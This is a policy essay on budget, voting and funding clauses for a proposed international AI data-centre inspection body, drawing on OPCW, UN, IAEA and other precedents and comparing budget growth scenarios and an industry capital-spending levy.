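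The founders capped capital at $500 million in the operating agreement but let the investing bodies raise the cap at a meeting, without a treaty amendment. They also made vetoes difficult. An important decision could pass either with two-thirds of the weighted votes, if at least four governors were in favour, or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their weight. A member with 40% of the votes could therefore block the first route alone but needed three allies to block the second. At the IMF, by contrast, the United States can block a quota increase alone with about 16% of the votes.

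Intelsat's funding model suits an organization that sells a service. States invested in Intelsat to get telephone and television links, but they have no similar reason to invest in inspections of their own data centres. An AI project that earned its income from use would also have an incentive to expand use, even when its safety staff advised waiting. WIPO has a similar incentive to increase patent applications, but that is unlikely to do comparable harm.

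It also needs a leading country that is willing to share control. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that the United States could have built a satellite system alone, but gave up some control for the public-relations benefits of an international organization. The American delegate's remarks at the UN in 2026 suggest much less interest in such a trade, at least with a body open to every state. The United States might respond differently to a body limited to allies.

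The same overview describes two bodies that tried other arrangements. States created the International Seabed Authority to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining, but without weighted voting it failed to bring in the United States. ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU. The EU has about 45% of the votes and other members have up to about 10% each, so the EU needs at least one ally to win a majority. But many ITER decisions require unanimity, which gives a member with 10% of the votes the same power to block them as the EU.

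## Charter clauses that would let an AI body grow

Suppose governments create an international body to inspect AI data centres and give it $50 million for its first year. Prices rise by 3% a year, and the workload grows by 20% a year as companies build more data centres. After ten years the work will cost about $310 million in first-year prices. The budget rules in its charter will partly determine how much of that work the body can pay for.

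| Year | The work costs | Zero nominal growth buys | Zero real growth buys | Inflation-proof budget, raised by half at each review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 86 | 46 | 50 | 75 |
| 6 | 149 | 42 | 50 | 113 |
| 9 | 258 | 38 | 50 | 169 |
| 10 | 310 | 37 | 50 | 169 |

*Millions of dollars in the prices of year 0, with reviews in years 3, 6 and 9.*

By year 10, a budget with zero nominal growth covers 12% of the work, one with zero real growth covers 16%, and the one with three reviews covers 55%. Better methods could make up the shortfall in the budget with three reviews if staff got about 6% more done per dollar every year for the decade. Under zero real growth, they would need to get 20% more done per dollar every year. The 20% annual growth in workload is only an assumption, but inspectors of a young industry could easily face something like it.

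### A vote after a fixed delay

> Members seek consensus on the budget. If they have not reached it when the budget comes up for decision, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours. The Conference then decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting.

This wording follows the OPCW's voting rule in *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would prevent a deadlock like the OSCE's, in which a few governments held up the whole budget for years. In November 2019, OPCW delegates failed to agree on a budget on a Wednesday, made no progress during the delay and passed it on Thursday afternoon, according to CBW Events' conference reports. The specialist blog The Trench reports in *OPCW* that two years later they passed another budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions.

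An AI body should not copy the OPCW's whole budget procedure. The OPCW's budget first goes through a 41-member Executive Council, which decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members. A draft needs 28 votes there, so if fourteen governments vote against it or abstain, they could hold up a budget that most of the membership wants.

The charter should also leave out the length of the budget period. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require annual budgets, so OPCW members could move to a two-year cycle by an ordinary decision in 2019. The IAEA's members have been waiting since 1999 for enough ratifications to do the same.

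Under majority voting, an outvoted contributor may pay late or leave. Majority voting also does little to make budgets grow. The OPCW's €74.5 million budget for 2009 was its fourth in a row with zero nominal growth, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Approve OPCW Budget, Not Report*. The 2026 budget is only 11% larger, far less than inflation since 2009. The OPCW lost some of its work as members destroyed their declared stockpiles, but members have also given it new work, such as identifying attackers in Syria.

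### A default budget that rises with prices

> If the Conference has not adopted a budget by 1 December, the current budget continues for the next year, increased by the rise in consumer prices. Members owe dues on that amount.

The OSCE's fallback rule does not adjust the budget for inflation. If it did, the €138.2 million budget would have risen to about €165 million by 2025, and no state could have frozen it just by withholding its agreement.

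Combined with two-thirds voting, this clause produces zero real growth whenever members cannot agree. More than a third of those voting could block a cut as well as an increase. That protects the body's purchasing power but does not fund a growing workload, and in the example the budget would stay at $50 million. The clause could even make larger increases harder to win, because a reluctant finance ministry could point out that the charter already provides for rising costs.

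Indexing the budget to inflation would also preserve funding for programmes that no longer deserve it, and no single price index would suit a body with staff in many countries. But legislatures may find indexing easier to accept than real growth. When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved American membership of the OPCW, it capped the country's yearly dues at $25 million and required officials to adjust the cap for consumer prices every three years.

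### Scheduled reviews of the total

> Every three years, starting in the third year, the Secretariat publishes the cost of the tasks that members have approved, and the external auditor checks it. Unless a majority of the members present and voting rejects the increase, the budget rises to that cost, but by no more than half.

A duty to hold a review is not enough, as the IMF's quota reviews have shown. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires reviews, normally every five years, which must take account of developments in science and technology, but it does not mention the budget among the things to review. The sample clause therefore increases the budget unless members stop it.

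Opponents would need at least half of the votes to reject an increase, whereas under the IMF's rule they need only a little over 15%. The clause is valuable because it makes increases harder to block, but large contributors would probably resist it more than any other clause for the same reason.

If a secretariat's own cost estimate will set its budget, it has a reason to estimate high. An auditor can check prices and staffing but may find it harder to judge how often a data centre needs inspection. The charter could require the estimate to start from something the secretariat does not control, such as the number of large data centres that governments have declared. Governments might then declare fewer, so inspectors would need ways to find undeclared ones.

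Less frequent reviews would also slow growth. With reviews only in years 5 and 10, two 50% increases would bring the budget to about $113 million instead of $169 million. To keep up with the workload, each of the three increases in the example would have to be about 84%. The 50% limit is a compromise that lets a government calculate its highest possible bill before it joins.

### A limit on any member's share

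> No member pays more than 15% of the assessed total. The other members divide the excess in proportion to their shares.

The United States and China together pay 42% of the UN's regular budget. Raphaël Viana David, who studies UN funding, says this leads the largest contributors to expect the organization to reflect their priorities, which he calls "major donor syndrome." He told GZERO Media, in *The UN's "major donor syndrome"*, that China and Russia had blocked or cut money for some investigations of human rights abuses. According to the same article, Washington told the UN in April 2026 that it would not release what it owed unless the UN cut costs and countered China's influence.

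If no member could pay more than 15% of the budget, the two largest contributors would pay 30% between them, and the other members' share would rise from 58% to 70%. Those members' bills would go up by about a fifth. On a budget of $50 million, they would pay an extra $6 million, split among perhaps 190 countries, which seems a low price for some independence from the two largest. But each later budget increase would also cost them about a fifth more than it would without the limit, so they might vote for fewer increases. The limit would do little to weaken a large member's threat to leave, since such a member has more than money to offer an AI inspectorate.

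Setting a member's share above what its legislature will pay is also risky. In 1994, the US Congress capped the American share of UN peacekeeping at 25%, but the UN now assesses it at 26.15%. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service attributes the growth of peacekeeping arrears to this gap. The gap cannot be the main cause of the present $2.95 billion debt, however. It accounts for about $66 million of the $1.5 billion that the UN asked the United States to pay in 2025, and at that rate the debt would have taken more than 40 years to build up. Still, a government that pays all its own law allows should not fall further into debt each year.

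### Limits on earmarked money

> The body accepts money for a named purpose only if the approved programme includes that purpose. It transfers 15% of each such contribution to the core budget. Contributions for named purposes may not exceed a quarter of the core budget unless the Conference agrees by a two-thirds vote.

WHO's constitution has no such limits, which allowed earmarked money to far exceed dues there. The transfer in the sample clause would address the IAEA's narrower complaint that donors do not pay the cost of managing their gifts. If a donor gave $10 million for a testing laboratory, $1.5 million of it would go to general expenses.

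The limit on earmarked gifts rises with the core budget. With a core budget of $50 million, earmarked gifts could reach $12.5 million. Donors that wanted to earmark more would first have to support higher dues or win a vote for an exception.

But a strict limit could harm the body if dues did not grow. In year 10 of the example, a body under zero real growth would be $260 million short and would struggle to justify refusing a $20 million gift. Graham's research on the UN also suggests that many donors would spend the money elsewhere. The transfer is therefore the safer half of the clause, and the limit makes sense only where other clauses let the core budget rise.

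Two additions to the charter would give willing governments a better way to pay. The first would let any member put extra money into the core budget without changing anyone else's dues, which a fixed scale normally prevents. The second would copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's requirement to divide the budget into separate chapters for verification and administration. Governments could then see how much of their money paid for inspections without being able to choose which ones.

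### A reserve that keeps unspent money

> The body keeps unspent money until its reserve equals the yearly dues of its largest contributor. It returns any further surplus only from money it has received, and only to members that have paid in full.

Before the UN suspended refunds of money it had never received, it stood to lose about $225 million in peacekeeping funds on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua. *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that total arrears across the UN's regular budget, peacekeeping and tribunals had passed $6.5 billion by then. A new body could easily avoid this refund problem by limiting refunds to money it has received, from the start.

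A reserve large enough to replace the largest contributor for a year costs more. If that member pays 22% of a $50 million budget, the reserve should be $11 million. The IAEA secretariat's proposed reserve of one-twelfth of the budget would be only about $4 million. The OPCW had a reserve of nearly 10% and used it up in 2026. Limiting each member's share to 15% would reduce the reserve needed to $7.5 million.

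Members would have to build up the reserve before anyone had missed a payment, and some will object to a secretariat holding funds that nobody has approved for spending. The fixed upper limit partly meets that objection. A reserve also only postpones cuts, which the body would have to make if the largest contributor paid nothing for a second year.

### Penalties for late payment

> A member that owes at least one year's dues loses its vote and any seat on the Board until it pays. Late dues bear interest. A legislature's refusal to provide the money does not count as a circumstance beyond the member's control.

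At the UN and the OPCW, a member loses its vote only when it owes about two years' dues. A state responsible for 22% of the budget can therefore owe almost 44% of a year's budget and still vote. A one-year threshold in an AI body's charter would halve the amount a state could owe before losing its vote.

The last sentence of the clause rules out an exception found in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members restore a debtor's vote if it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. In 1997 the U.S. Senate declared that this exception should cover the United States whenever Congress did not provide the full amount, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to authorize payment. The declaration does not bind the OPCW. But most democracies need their parliament's approval to spend money, so if other members accepted the argument, almost none of these democracies would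 lose their vote for not paying.

Some evidence suggests that large contributors care about their vote. *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*, a UNN article relaying a Reuters report, says that the United States paid the UN $725 million in September 2026, and that a UN spokesman said the country no longer risked losing its vote in 2027. It still owed the regular budget $1.312 billion. An American official had earlier linked payment to UN reforms, so the threat to the vote may not have been decisive. If it was, it led the United States to pay little more than it needed to keep its vote.

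Smaller states have less leeway. Venezuela lost its vote in the General Assembly while owing $38 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. Harsher penalties have drawbacks for any state, because a government without a vote has less reason to remain a member, and interest adds to a debt it may never pay.

### Dues tied to the size of the industry

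A charter could tie the body's income to the AI industry, much as most of WIPO's income depends on patent filings, so that the body could grow without asking members for larger budgets. The simplest version is a levy on companies' capital spending, the money they put into data centres, chips and other equipment.

> Each member pays 0.01% of the yearly capital spending of the largest technology companies based on its territory.

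The four largest American spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google. They spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*, so the levy would have raised $41 million. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reports that they plan to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, which would raise up to about $73 million.

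| Year | Capital spending (billions) | Levy (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250 | 25 | – |
| 2025 | 410 | 41 | +64% |
| 2026 (plans) | 725 | 73 | +77% |
| 2027 (one analyst's expectation) | 1,000 | 100 | +38% |

*US dollars; the levy is 0.01% of spending.*

The figures for 2024 and 2027 come from analyst Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The 2024 figure is derived from his comparison with a recent quarter. The levy would quadruple in three years, while a workload growing by 20% a year would rise by 73%. The companies' combined spending plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, which would increase the levy by at least $8 million. By October the range was $720–740 billion, as EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) also reports.

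Spending could fall just as sharply. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in late October 2026 after disappointing results. Amazon's free cash flow had gone from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion over the previous year. These figures don't prove that spending will fall, and the companies expect to spend more in 2027. But if spending reached $1 trillion and then returned to its 2025 level, the levy would fall from $100 million to $41 million in one year.

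Basing the levy on a three-year average of spending would reduce the immediate effect of a fall in spending. In that scenario, the levy would raise about $71 million both in 2027 and in the year of the fall. Income would decline later if spending stayed low, but the body would have time to adjust. The drawback is that income would also lag behind spending when the industry was growing quickly.

The more basic problem is that, even with averaging, a levy on capital spending would depend on what companies buy, while inspectors have to watch everything already in use. Google gives its servers a useful life of about six years and its data centres between seven and 40, so if construction stopped, most of the inspection work would remain but the levy would almost disappear. Computing capacity in use would be a better base, although someone would have to measure it.

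Companies can also move spending out of the levy's base. Meta holds a 20% stake in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the finished buildings. Fitzgerald does not know whether even that 20% will appear in Meta's reported capital spending. A levy on the four companies would miss the partners' 80%, about $33 billion, and so raise $3.3 million less.

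A levy would also make the body far more dependent on one country. Under the companies' October spending plans, it would raise about $22 million from Amazon, $20 million from Alphabet, $17 million from Microsoft and $14 million from Meta. All four companies are under American jurisdiction, so Congress could stop the body's entire income by refusing to pass a tax or approve a payment. Under the UN scale, Congress could withhold only 22%. Including Chinese companies would add a second large source of income, but it would give China similar leverage. Limiting each state's share to 15% would prevent either country from having that much leverage, but it would also remove most of the link between the body's income and the industry's spending.

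The industry's growth is more useful as a measure of an AI body's workload than as a way to divide its costs. The number or capacity of data centres could determine how much the total budget rises at each scheduled review, while a scale based on national income could determine each member's share. The body could then grow with its industry without depending on the country where most of the largest companies are based. The IMO, by contrast, uses shipping tonnage to divide its costs but not to set the total.

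### Would large contributors join?

States may refuse to join a body if they cannot cap its cost. The United States, a large contributor to the OPCW, set its own cap when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, reports that the Senate vote was 74 to 26, seven more than the two-thirds needed. Other members could outvote the United States on the budget under the treaty, but the Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval, including the $25 million cap on dues. The President could exceed the cap only if he certified that a shortage of money would prevent certain inspections or harm national security, and Congress agreed. For up to ten years, he could also pay extra for verifying the destruction of weapons and their factories.

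The cap has probably cost the OPCW little. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the cap should now be around $50 million, while US dues for 2026 were €17 million. A faster-growing body would reach such a cap much sooner. In the ten-year example, a state with a 22% share would owe $24.8 million after the second review, just below a cap of $25 million in starting prices. After the third review it would owe $37 million, leaving $12 million unpaid each year.

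A limit on each increase is the best safeguard the charter can include. It lets a finance ministry calculate before joining that its yearly bill cannot exceed $37 million in year 10, about 5% of what the United States owed the UN's regular budget for 2026. Some governments would still refuse. If the United States stayed out and nobody replaced its share, the body could still have $132 million in year 10, far more than the $50 million it would have with American membership and zero real growth. But it would have no right to inspect data centres in the United States, where the largest companies are based. For an inspectorate, losing that access could easily outweigh the extra money.

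Budget control is also a means of accountability. Brett Schaefer, who sat on the UN committee that advises on members' dues, told GZERO Media that it was not unreasonable for the two largest contributors to want more control. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026* reports that the American delegate praised the committee for "embracing common sense reform" when it approved cuts, and claimed a saving of $570 million in his country's assessment. The regular budget alone cannot account for that sum, because the American share of 22% of even a 15% cut would be only about $130 million. But governments do win reforms by controlling money, and the IAEA's experience suggests that secretariats sometimes need the pressure.

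The sample clauses would leave much of this control in place. Two-thirds of those voting could still cut the budget, and half could reject an increase at a review. A single government or a small group could no longer freeze everything until it got its way, which would be a loss if it were right about waste. The charter could compensate by creating an independent audit office from the start. In 1997 the US Senate ordered the government to withhold half of American dues to the OPCW, after the first year, until the organization had such an office. Auditors can find waste without stopping inspections, though they cannot decide whether a task is worth its cost.

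No clause can compel a large contributor to pay. The Senate's conditions also barred any payment to the OPCW without an appropriation by Congress, whatever the treaty required. A treaty can even limit how members respond, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by forbidding them to expel anyone. Penalties may influence a government that values its vote, as the American payment in September 2026 suggests, but one that is ready to leave can ignore them. The charter can then only limit the damage, by giving that government a lower share and the organization a larger reserve.

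### If only two or three clauses can be won

The two-thirds vote should come first, because without it any one government can block a larger budget and most later fixes to the financial rules. The inflation-proof default budget should come second, because the vote alone did not stop long budget freezes at the IAEA, WHO or OPCW, where contributors only had to prevent agreement on an increase. With both clauses, a determined minority could hold the budget at $50 million in starting-year prices but not push it lower.

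The third clause should be the scheduled review with an automatic increase, which would raise the budget in real terms without needing a new majority each time. An industry levy could do the same, but it would expose the body's income to swings in spending and to decisions in one country. If large contributors will not accept increases of 50%, smaller increases would still help. Three increases of 25% would bring the budget to about $98 million in year 10, nearly twice what zero real growth allows.

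Members can add most of the other clauses later by an ordinary vote, provided the charter does not forbid it, but it would be unwise to delay the reserve and the refund rule. The UN's members could always have stopped returning money to themselves that they had never paid in, but they took four decades to do so after the problem became clear. A new body could adopt both at its first session, before any member owes it money.
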